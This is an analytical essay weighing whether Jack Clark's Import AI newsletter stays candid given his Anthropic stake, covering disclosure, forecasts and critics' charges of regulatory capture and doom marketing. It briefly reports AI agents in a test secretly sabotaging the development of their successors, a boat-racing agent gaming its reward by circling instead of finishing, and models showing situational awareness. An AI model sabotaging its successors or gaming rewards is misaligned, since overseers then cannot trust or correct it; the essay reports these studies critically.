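# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter and the independence of commentators inside AI labs

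## What Import AI is and what positions its author has held

Import AI is a newsletter about AI research. Jack Clark started it in 2016, the year he left his job as a technology reporter at Bloomberg, and by late 2026 he had reached issue 480. For nearly all of that time he has also worked for companies that build the systems he writes about, first OpenAI and now Anthropic. He founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with six colleagues. It went public in November 2026, and his shares are worth more than $20 billion.

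That makes him a lab insider, meaning someone who works for or owns part of a company that builds frontier AI models, the most capable models at a given time. He sees the work he writes about up close and has a large financial stake in how it goes.

On the newsletter's About page, Clark says he aims to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to many people. He believes closing this information gap will help societies stay stable through a period of great change. The regular issues are free to read on his site. Paying subscribers can comment on posts and get early access to special essays and analysis, some of which he plans to release to everyone later. He calls the paid tier an experiment.

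The readership figures come from biographical notes, so they are probably Clark's own count. The biography on Clark's site gives 70,000 readers a week. It has no date, but it lists positions that ended in 2024 alongside a job title he gave up in March 2026, so he probably wrote it between those dates. A newer note from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts the number above 100,000. Barr (2025), in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*, described Import AI as one of the most popular AI email newsletters and one that many researchers follow. Alistair Barr was Clark's editor at Bloomberg and plainly likes him, but the description fits the contents, which are written for readers willing to sit through details of chip clusters and benchmark scoring.

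### What an issue contains

Issues 478 to 480 contain thirteen items. Most cover new AI papers and company announcements, but issue 480 also includes a 2016 NASA paper on building industry on the moon, and issue 479 includes a US intelligence report on weapons in space. Items begin with a headline and a one-line teaser, followed by a summary with many quotations, a comment labeled "Why this matters", and a link to the source.

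All three issues close with a very short science fiction story, headed "Tech Tales", and a note on what inspired it. In issue 480's story, a therapist machine sees its clients as shapes in a high-dimensional space and tries to sculpt them into better ones. A second machine watches the first, and thousands of people watch the second. Clark lists therapy, the oversight of automated systems, and spies and double agents as his inspirations. Issues occasionally include something longer, such as the text in issue 477 of a speech he gave at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026.

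The first item in *Import AI 480* combines solid news with a broad opinion. The news is that a startup, Physical Superintelligence, had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones and had been open since 2008. Clark opens with the opinion that it is becoming unremarkable for computers to extend human knowledge, much as it became unremarkable a few years ago for them to recognise objects in pictures. He then presents the proof as the latest example.

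The middle of the item is almost entirely quoted from the startup's blog post. The startup says that its research system ran on a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the result. This much is straight reporting, but the quotation also includes the startup's own claim to have settled one of the most fundamental questions in quantum computing, which Clark repeats without adding an outside opinion.

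Clark then comments on the item under the label "Why this matters – we are in the singularity". He defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. He believes that its early stages have begun, and he calls research like this a taste of it. One theorem cannot support that claim, because the definition compares the speed of progress with the speed of human understanding, and the item measures neither. Clark does mark the claim as a belief, and he refers readers to the speech in issue 477 for the longer argument. Still, attaching such a big thesis to news that nobody needs to doubt makes the thesis seem more certain.

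The model was Anthropic's. Clark includes the startup's mention of Anthropic in a quotation but does not add that he co-founded Anthropic and owns part of it. Regular readers already know this, but someone who reads the item in a forwarded email may not.

The label "Why this matters" is only a rough guide to where Clark gives his opinion. Another item in issue 480 covers Core Automation, a startup that trained a single model across two clusters of chips about 9,000 miles apart. The text under the label contains only two quotations from the company. Clark gives his own reading earlier, in the summary, where he says that new startups struggle to buy enough computing power in one place.

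Clark also points out the limits of AI systems and research results. In issue 479 he covered Realtime-Bench, a set of 50 web and game tasks in which acting too slowly counts as failure. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 36% of the time with the clock running, while models that reasoned at length came closer to 70% or even 80% with it paused. Clark told readers to take the low scores as a guide to where AI agents will fail. In issue 478 he wrote that one project, a search for new magnetic materials by a team of AI agents, was "not a meaningful result in itself". His larger point was that such agents can now do, with some direction from a knowledgeable person, what used to take a team months. Over a year of issues, Clark publishes a great many summaries and also makes a continuing argument about the pace of AI progress.

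### From reporter to head of public benefit

Clark came to AI as a journalist. He covered data centres and distributed systems for The Register, a British technology news site, and joined Bloomberg in 2014. The newsletter's working method dates from then. In June 2026 he told the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that he had spent two years printing out research papers and charting the progress they reported, in areas such as computer vision and Atari games, until he saw the same upward curve everywhere. The interview appears in The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*. He regularly advised Barr to "just read the research papers".

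Clark's abrupt move from journalism to OpenAI began in 2015 at an AI conference in Canada, where he interviewed Greg Brockman, who was then helping to set up the lab. After the interview, he switched off his recorder and asked how he could work there. Clark told this story to the music producer Rick Rubin, and 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, retells it. By his own account, he knew as he asked that he could no longer be an objective reporter.

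Clark kept in touch with OpenAI over the following months before leaving Bloomberg in the summer of 2016. On 2 August he wrote to a colleague, Joe Weisenthal, that AI was "more important than anything else". Barr, for whom he had covered Google and AI, told him that joining OpenAI was a terrible idea.

At OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old, Clark worked on strategy and communications and later became policy director. After more than four years there, he left in December 2020 with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic, which has since become OpenAI's main competitor. Alongside these jobs, he was a founding member of the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI progress with data, and sat on the US government's National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee from 2021 to 2024. He kept writing Import AI throughout, so almost all of it was written while he worked at an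 AI lab, and there is no long run of issues from before he joined one to compare with those he wrote afterwards.

Sources disagree about Clark's present title. Axios (2024) correctly called him Anthropic's head of policy in January 2024, and the biography on his own site still lists that title. Anthropic has since announced that Clark is its Head of Public Benefit and leads the new Anthropic Institute, and that Sarah Heck has taken over as Head of Public Policy. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) dates the change to 11 March 2026. Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026) used the new title that September in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*.

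The change of job matters more to the newsletter than a new title usually would. Anthropic's policy team works on subjects where the company has its own priorities, such as export controls and infrastructure, while the Institute studies how AI affects society and tells the public about it. The Institute combines three existing teams, which test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use AI, and track its effect on jobs and the economy. Anthropic promises that the Institute will report "candidly", and points out that it has access to information that only the builders of frontier systems have.

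So Clark's paid work has shifted, at least on paper, from arguing the company's case to informing the public, which is nearly the same purpose he gives for Import AI. He seems aware that this is odd. In the preface to issue 477, he described himself as a narrator of what is happening in AI, one of the agents behind it, and a translator between communities, and wrote that he was trying to be truthful and "clear about my own culpability".

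### What Clark owns

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Forbes estimated each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Clark, to be worth $3.7 billion. By September, Forbes had Clark on its list of the 400 richest Americans with $15.5 billion, according to 凤凰网.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, and the market valued it at more than $1 trillion (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). FutureSearch (2026) reports that Clark held 238.9 million shares, a figure it took from the final prospectus, the document that describes the company and the offer to investors. Those shares were worth about $23.2 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. He had also sold 3.4 million shares in the offering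 at $83 each, for about $280 million before tax.

The seven co-founders may not sell any more shares for 365 days, so the price Clark can get depends on what investors think of Anthropic in late 2027. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. FutureSearch does not subtract the pledged shares from the value of Clark's stake, because the pledge is a commitment about the future. If Clark fulfilled it at the first-day price, he would keep shares worth about $4.6 billion.

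The pledge weakens the crudest charge against Clark, that he writes to get rich, but it does not make him indifferent to the share price. Each one-dollar rise in the price adds about $239 million to the value of his holding, and he may care a good deal about how much he has to give, even if he plans to give most of it away. Roberto Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how Anthropic's staff approach decisions about safety. He was talking about decisions on models, but the same worry applies to what a founder chooses to write.

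The newsletter's About page includes very little of this. Clark writes there that he is "a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI safety and research company" and was previously policy director of OpenAI, "an AI deployment company". He does not mention his shares, his present job at Anthropic or how he handles items about the company. The two descriptions are also not neutral. Both companies do safety research and sell access to their models, but a reader who knew neither would think that only OpenAI was a commercial business.

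### Three questions inside "independent"

A person has a conflict of interest when their money, job or loyalties could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not they actually do. By this definition, Clark has one whenever he writes about Anthropic, its rivals or rules for the industry. Pointing this out is not an accusation. He also had one at Bloomberg during the months when he was covering AI and hoping to work for OpenAI.

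The usual remedy is to disclose the conflict to readers, either once in general or beside each item it affects. The About page has a general disclosure, but the item on the quantum proof has none beside it. Either kind of disclosure helps readers allow for the conflict but does not remove it.

Whether Import AI is "independent" is less clear, because the word covers at least three questions and people who argue about it often answer different ones.

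Editorial independence means that nobody else controls what a writer publishes. Clark says on the About page that he writes the newsletter himself, but he doesn't say there whether anybody at Anthropic sees it before it goes out. His rank as a co-founder probably protects him from interference. The founders effectively choose three of Anthropic's seven directors, NPR reports, and nobody can dissolve the trust that appoints the other four without the consent of all seven founders. Few people at the company can tell Clark what to cut. A junior researcher with a blog would have much less freedom.

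Clark's rank counts against him on the separate question of who gains from the text because, unlike the junior researcher, he owns 239 million shares. A writer can have complete editorial independence and a huge financial stake at the same time. Critics who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit, are talking about gain, so the fact that nobody edits Clark's copy would not answer them.

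The last is whether he is candid, which means saying what he believes, even when it harms his employer, and not leaving out what matters. Readers can test the first part to some extent by looking for passages that Anthropic would rather not see in print. Omission is much harder to test. On Odd Lots in June 2026, Weisenthal asked whether Anthropic understood the US administration's security concerns about its newest models. Clark answered that he could not go into many specifics while talks were under way, according to The Transcript Desk. Listeners could hear that he was holding something back, but newsletter readers cannot tell when he leaves a subject out for the same reason.

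## The case for trusting an insider's commentary

Clark's job at an AI company gives him more reason to leave things out of his newsletter than an outside writer would have, but it also means he knows things that outsiders don't. He is open about his role, some of what he says could cost him money, and he makes forecasts that readers can check. These are all good reasons to take him seriously, but some justify much less trust than others.

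### What an insider knows

Clark went on paternity leave from Anthropic in November 2025 and came back in late February. The company had released its Opus 4.6 model while he was away, and he found that some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and instead gave the work to the model and checked what it produced. Staff were also looking for ways to show how much of an internal document Claude had written and how much of it they endorsed. Clark described these changes in a lecture at Oxford in May, which he printed in *Import AI 458* (2026). An outside journalist would have needed a source inside the company to write the same account.

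In October, Clark told an IMF audience that Anthropic's researchers now produce "almost 10 times the amount of code" that they did in the company's first four years. Only Anthropic has the data, so readers have to take his word for it. The figure is also hard to interpret. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and he did not say whether he meant code per researcher or in total, which matters because Anthropic has grown a great deal since those early years.

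Very little of the newsletter depends on this kind of knowledge. In May, Clark published a long essay in *Import AI 455* (2026) arguing that AI systems will soon do AI research without people, and he wrote that his reasoning came "primarily from public information". His evidence includes publicly available scores on two benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On the hardest tasks in CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code, scores rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

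However, some of the most striking figures in the essay are public but not independent, because they come from Anthropic. In one test that Anthropic ran, Claude models tried to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026.

Outsiders do check Clark's public claims. In the IMF lecture he said that the best score had risen from 8% to 67.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and from 2% to 94% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) pointed out that the model that scored 67.7% had used tools, which matters when comparing its score with others. The FrontierMath figure covered 295 problems and left out a separate tier of 43. Neither detail changes the direction of the trend,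 but Clark should have mentioned them.

Clark has skill as well as access. He has read AI papers every week for ten years, and he got involved in the AI Index because he had already made the graphs that its academic founders were thinking about. In *Import AI 482*, he picked out a Chinese benchmark for using AI to speed up software on Huawei's chips. Most general reporters would have skipped it. He explained that better software could help China close the gap with the Western chips that export controls deny it. Readers can follow the link and judge whether he has understood the paper, so they can benefit without trusting him very much.

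Clark's access is less useful to readers, because he can't tell them most of what he sees. It may still shape his judgement in ways they can't detect. In issue 478 he cited public scores when he predicted that models would master ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding software from scratch, by the end of 2027. He may also have seen an unreleased model do better, but readers can't tell from the item.

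### The IMF lecture and his account of his role

Clark gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, to an audience of mostly economists, bankers and policymakers. He published the text two days later in *Import AI 477* (2026). In the title, he says he told the IMF that the singularity has begun.

Clark defined the singularity much as he later did in issue 480, as progress so fast that "it is hard for humans to keep up", and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He credits the idea to the writer Vernor Vinge, but Vinge's 1993 version was more demanding. It involved progress driven by minds greater than ours, and a point after which our existing models of the world would be useless. Clark's definition only requires that people struggle to keep up, and mathematicians trying to make sense of this year's AI proofs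 might say that they already do.

Clark's argument moves from software to science to economic growth. He said AI systems already write code better than most engineers and began to do original science in 2026. The same few models work across many fields. Frontier science takes creativity, so he expects a model that succeeds at it to succeed at many other things, including AI research. New ideas drive growth, and good ones have been getting more expensive to find. He asked what would happen if the world's ten million or so scientists could direct a billion virtual ones.

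The step from creative science to general ability is the weakest. In May Clark had warned that mathematics and computer science might be "oddly amenable to AI-driven invention", in which case success there would be weaker evidence about other fields. In the lecture he added examples from biology and robotics but did not repeat the warning.

Clark wants governments to build laboratories, robots and data centres quickly, so that more countries share in the benefits. But he also wants the world to develop AI itself "slowly and deliberately", under "unusual and serious rules" for the companies involved, including his own.

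In the introduction to issue 477, Clark openly calls himself narrator, agent and translator. He says that he takes his responsibility "extremely seriously" and describes his effort to be truthful about it as a "forever work-in-progress". This is better than posing as a bystander, because readers who know that he is helping to cause the events he reports can ask whether he would report them the same way if he weren't involved.

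But the published lecture describes Clark's role without mentioning his stake in Anthropic. Nine days after he gave it, the company announced plans to sell shares. Clark had just told finance officials that their countries should invest in data centres and the AI supply chain, which would benefit any company that sells AI. The advice may be right, and most of the audience surely knew that a founder of Anthropic owned part of it, but "culpability", the word he uses in the introduction, suggests guilt about harm rather than a chance of profit.

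### Statements that could cost him

A statement against interest, meaning one that harms the speaker, is stronger evidence of what the speaker believes, because people rarely lie to their own disadvantage.

As a made-up example, suppose that founders who believe in their product praise it 95% of the time, and founders with private doubts praise it 90% of the time. You then learn almost nothing about a founder's beliefs from hearing praise. Now suppose that founders who believe AI is dangerous say so half the time, while those who don't believe it say so only 5% of the time, because warnings are bad for business. A warning then makes the odds that the founder believes it ten times higher. If warnings did no harm to business, or helped it, founders who didn't believe them would issue them too. Even a statement that does the speaker great harm shows only that the speaker is sincere, not that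 the statement is right.

Clark has said several things that seem to go against Anthropic's interests. At Oxford he said that there are plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think that building it carries no risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* is typical of the headlines that followed. He also said that slowing AI down would probably be good, if the world could do it in an orderly way. In a Bangkok interview published in Bhatt's *Bangkok*, he told the editor of the IMF's magazine that AI companies should have to disclose how they test and secure their systems.

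Anthropic itself says that this kind of talk can harm the company. In October it published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic says there that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It warns of closer scrutiny, and says that the government might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and visa decisions. It expects to keep speaking out despite these risks.

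Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in these filings, partly because investors can sue over the ones they omit, so the warning doesn't show that the cost is large. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, did publicly attack Clark over his essay in *Import AI 431* (2025). Clark would also share in any damage to Anthropic, because a fall in its share price would reduce the value of his stake.

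But the same statements can also help Anthropic. Clark partly explained why in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He compared AI companies to carmakers that had mostly been selling to teenagers, who ask how fast the car goes. Now businesses with fleets were starting to ask about seat belts and accident rates. A founder who talks about danger appeals to those businesses. He may also attract researchers who worry about AI and want an employer who shares the worry. For investors, a warning that AI will soon build itself is also a claim about how much such an AI would be worth. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* made a similar point about the Anthropic Institute, which it called "a positioning play" as well as a source of warnings. Clark answered that the motivation has always been to "tell the whole story", good and bad.

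So it makes sense to consider how much each statement would hurt Anthropic. The extinction warning applies to every company's models and makes all of them sound powerful. Clark's support for a slowdown depends on other companies and countries slowing too, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. Mandatory disclosure is more concrete, though it would bind rivals as well. An item in issue 481 is better evidence of candour than any of these, because it reports something specific and unwelcome about a product Anthropic sells. It describes a test in which AI agents secretly sabotaged the development of their successors, and names Claude Opus 5 as one of the two models that succeeded most often.

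### Forecasts and their record

Readers can judge Clark's forecasts by whether they come true, without having to work out his motives. This is the best argument for trusting him, but so far there isn't much of a record to check.

In the interview with Cowen, recorded in March 2025, Clark estimated US growth ten years out: "my bear case on all of this is 3 percent", with a bull case of "something like 5 percent". Cowen replied that he hears 20 and 30% all the time and finds such numbers absurd. Clark was cautious because he thinks AI people underestimate the physical world. His examples were self-driving cars and a paper in which robot hands managed a 60% success rate, which he considered too low for a robot that holds his baby. He said that many of his colleagues would call him an unrealistic pessimist. The low estimate counts in his favour, since a founder who only wanted to sell AI would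 have picked a bigger number.

The forecast can't be checked until around 2035, when it will be right if the US economy is growing by 3 to 5% a year, up from the average of about 2.2% that Cowen gave. Clark seems to have moved on from it. By May 2026 he was predicting "a boom in economic activity the likes of which we have never seen", which suggests growth above 5%, since the US has grown faster than that in several years since the Second World War. In Bangkok he cited Anthropic modelling in which US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks and spreads quickly. He presented this as a scenario rather than a prediction. From roughly $31 trillion in 2025, it would require growth of about 7% a year, or between 4 and 5% if the total includes inflation. Neither talk mentions the old range, so readers can't tell whether he has dropped it.

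Clark told Cowen, "I've consistently underestimated AI progress", and added that he might be doing so again with his growth figures. Admitting mistakes is a good sign in a forecaster, but these are comfortable for him to admit because they all imply that his company's technology is better than he expected. He also said that Anthropic had documents from the year before predicting that Claude would soon write most of its code, but outsiders can't check them.

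In issue 455, Clark gave a "60%+" chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Later in the same essay, he gave about 60% for a stricter test, that "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He also wrote that if it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, this would reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm". Clark deserves credit for saying in advance what he would conclude from being wrong, which forecasters seldom do.

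Clark should be held to the stricter wording, which requires a leading model to carry out the whole job of training its successor, with no human researchers doing part of the work. In his interview with Axios, he described telling a system to "make a better version of yourself" and having it do so completely on its own, so the successor should also be an improvement. The phrase "able to" is still a problem, because a lab might have such a model and choose not to let it try, or try and not announce the result. Anthropic, Clark's company, has promised to publish more about how AI is speeding up its work, but the public may have to rely on it to learn whether he was right.

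The evidence so far supports Clark's view but doesn't settle it. In October, he wrote in issue 476 that he now thought it "more likely we'll see full RSI become possible in 2027" than in 2028, though he did not give a new percentage. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Clark had previously named creativity as the main obstacle. He changed his forecast because of AI's progress in mathematics and the results of TasteVal, a benchmark on which the best model beat human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. But TasteVal gives the model a research problem, so it doesn't test whether the model can choose a good one.

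Other results in the newsletter show how much is left to do. FrontierML, which Clark covered in issue 481, gives agents money to spend on training models for 21 tasks. With $200 per task, the best agent gained 58.8 points and a human researcher gained 66.1. In issue 478, Clark reported that one person at the startup Mirendil, working with AI, had trained a decent coding model in three and a half months. He estimated that a year earlier this would have taken a team of at least ten. Mirendil said fully autonomous self-improvement had not arrived yet.

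Even in 2029, this forecast alone won't reveal much about Clark's judgement, because someone who says 60% expects to be wrong 40% of the time. Readers would need many forecasts with clear terms, and some of his others are much easier to check than the rest. At Oxford he predicted that by November 2026 AI would be "highly relevant" to both advancing biology and spreading bioweapon risks. That date has passed and he can reasonably claim to have been right, but the wording was so loose that he could hardly have been wrong. He also predicted that in April 2027 people and an AI would together make a discovery that later wins a Nobel Prize, which could take decades to check. His prediction that autonomous companies will be earning tens of millions of dollars by November 2027 is a much better test.

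Clark's forecast about ProgramBench can be checked. Every model scored zero when the test came out in May 2026, and by the autumn the best one was fully rebuilding 18.5% of the programs. Clark expects "some very high score" by the end of 2027. He didn't say how high, but if the best model is still failing half the tasks by then, he will have been wrong.

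## The case that his position compromises the commentary

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that suit it, of exaggerating them to sell its models and shares, and of playing them down. Some name Clark, and others criticize only the company. These charges rest on different evidence, though people tend to group them together as self-interest, and the third is hard to reconcile with the first two.

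### Regulatory capture

The best-known attack on Clark began with his own newsletter. On 13 October 2025 he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but when we turn on the light, Clark said, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

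Clark cited Anthropic's own test report on its newly released Sonnet 4.5 model, which recorded a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation. He also recalled a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game never finished the race, because it could score more by circling, crashing and setting itself on fire. He thought today's language models had the same basic problem. He could also see "a path to these systems starting to design their successors", though only in a very early form. He called himself an optimist about how far AI will go and about making it safe, but said he was also "deeply afraid".

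After all this, his requests were mild. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to children and mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems, which have goals their makers did not intend.

David Sacks replied the next day to Clark's X post sharing the essay. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Pietsch (2025) reported the reply for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. The accusation named only the company, but Clark was its head of policy at the time, as Lee (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. He was in charge of Anthropic's dealings with governments while telling readers to be afraid.

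Rules can favour a big company because much of the cost of obeying them is fixed. If a law required tests and paperwork that cost $5 million a year, a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend a quarter of it on compliance. The same cost would be negligible for Anthropic, which took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Frightened voters make such laws easier to pass, and one line in Clark's talk fits this argument: "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He was predicting a crisis, not wishing for one, but the line would understandably alarm someone who already suspected Anthropic.

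The charge can also be made without mentioning startups. Anthropic already publishes test reports and data on how people use its models at work. If the government required every lab to do the same, Anthropic would have less to change than a more secretive rival.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, as quoted in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. His reply addresses loyalty more than regulatory capture. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed a week later with a rebuttal that stressed his agreement with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). His best argument was that SB 53, a California AI transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue under $500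 million from its main duties. He added that Anthropic has no reason to hurt startups because they are among its most important customers.

Exempting startups is a good answer to what Sacks said, since a company that wanted to crush them would not support the exemption. It's a weaker answer to the version about secretive rivals, which are above the threshold. But a rule that is good for Anthropic can also be a good rule, and it seems strange to object to a requirement to publish safety tests because one company already publishes them.

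By the definition used for Clark, Sacks also had a conflict of interest when he accused Anthropic. He was a venture capitalist as well as an official, and venture capitalists make money from the kind of companies he said the rules were damaging. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that AI safety is a mere commercial tactic "a convenient line" for accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Sacks's conflict of interest and Clark's shares don't show that either man was wrong.

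### Doom marketing

Critics use the term "doom marketing" for warnings that also advertise how powerful a product is. The charge became much louder in June 2026. On 1 June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. On 4 June, it published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, which warned that AI might soon be able to develop its own successors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the two events side by side and recalled the old complaint that Anthropic hypes its products as "so good that they're bad".

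The paper combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal figures. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

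The most interesting test concerned research judgement, which Favaro and Clark consider the main thing that AI still lacks. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time, according to a footnote.

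That footnote and some of the other caveats are hard to reconcile with a simple advertising campaign. The paper says that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also reports a staff survey in which the median researcher claimed about four times as much output with AI, then says the real gain was probably lower. However, the eightfold figure also appears near the top of the paper without the warning, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, repeated it the next day, also without the warning. A writer as experienced as Clark must know which numbers reporters will pick up.

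The paper, which many people read as a call for a pause, says that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and that Anthropic expects it would do so if other leading developers did the same and everyone could check. No system for checking this exists. The paper also argues that one lab pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would mostly change who is in front. This may well be right, but it means Anthropic could publish the paper and carry on exactly as before. Nolan pointed out that in February the company had dropped its promise never to train a model without first guaranteeing adequate safety measures.

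Clark answers the charge of marketing by saying that the world needs to know the truth about where AI is going. On the day the paper came out, he said it was best to "socialize the concept and basically give people a sense of what's coming" (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

Anthropic makes dramatic announcements often enough that the three-day gap could be a coincidence. Four weeks earlier, its new institute had published a research agenda that claimed "early signs" of AI helping to build AI. If a company makes an announcement like this about once a month, the chance that one falls within a week before or after any given date is between a third and a half. The period in which Clark's writing could look suspiciously timed was also long. In December 2025, *Anthropic plows toward an IPO* (Nusca, 2025) discussed the company's plans to go public, so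 almost anything Clark published in 2026 came shortly before a share sale.

Timing could show that Anthropic had a motive and an opportunity, but not that the motive caused the paper or whether the paper is true. A change of message as the sale approached would be better evidence. Clark's message did get stronger, from an early "path" in October 2025 to odds of 60% in May, but he had described that path before the December report, and AI also got much better in those months. This pattern is consistent with both advertising and honest alarm. Telling them apart requires asking whether AI research inside Anthropic was really speeding up, a question the evaluator METR later asked.

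A related criticism doesn't depend on timing. On 26 October 2026 MIT Technology Review published *Will the real Anthropic please stand up*, by its senior AI editor, Will Douglas Heaven. Its main target was Anthropic's S-1, which was public by then. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Heaven called how the company presents itself a master class in "narrative capture" and used Clark's IMF lecture as an example. Heaven argues that nobody knows what AI will do, so people seize on whatever confident story is available, and that Anthropic supplies one in which the technology is mysterious, dangerous and inevitable, and Anthropic is the company to trust with it. The full argument appears in a Chinese translation, 观察者网's *Anthropic，以"救世主"为名粉饰万亿野心* (2026).

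Heaven does not say that the story is false. This makes the criticism harder to answer than a charge of lying, and also harder to test, since almost any account of the future from an AI company would be open to it. For a newsletter, a fair test is whether readers also hear from people who see things differently. In a small example from issue 431, after his speech about creatures in the dark, Clark summarised an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Its baseline was that AI would add a fraction of a percentage point to GDP, though it also sketched scenarios of abundance and extinction. Readers did get the sober view, but Clark told them that the main reason to read the piece was its funny graph, which plotted the extreme scenarios.

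The newsletter could also help Anthropic's marketing without containing any. In a blog post about Clark's *Politico* interview, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore predictions from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he takes Clark more seriously because of his "excellent long-running newsletter". Clark earned this trust with ten years of careful summaries, and it carries over when he writes on behalf of Anthropic, as he did in June.

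### Understatement

Many people who worry about AI safety, including old allies of Anthropic, think the company says too little about the danger or works against rules strong enough to deal with it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company and the movement that helped create it.

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the proposal it was based on and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he objected mainly that it would have overridden a great deal of state law. He concluded that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

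Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language at policymakers' request. He said it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the ideas were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that a company circulating a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for, and if it begins with a compromise, they are unlikely to end up with anything stronger. Cimino's explanation doesn't really address this objection.

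The draft also makes Sacks's accusation look odd. He had blamed Anthropic for a frenzy of state regulation, but a year later the company proposed overriding much of it. That proposal could also be called capture, since a single federal law that a company helped write would suit it better than many state laws written by others.

This criticism is of the company rather than Clark, who had handed over the policy job in March. Cimino defended the draft. But Clark gave his IMF lecture, in which he called for serious rules, on the same Saturday that Mowshowitz first wrote about the leak. Readers who want to know how serious he is about such rules could reasonably ask him whether the draft met his own standard.

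Mowshowitz read the S-1 in the same spirit, writing that it mentions existential risk only briefly and "in the passive voice", and mostly treats aligning AI as an ordinary engineering problem. He thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. At the same time, he took the company's core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, which Favaro and Clark had warned about in June. He did not name Clark in any of his ten main takeaways. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained instead that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors.

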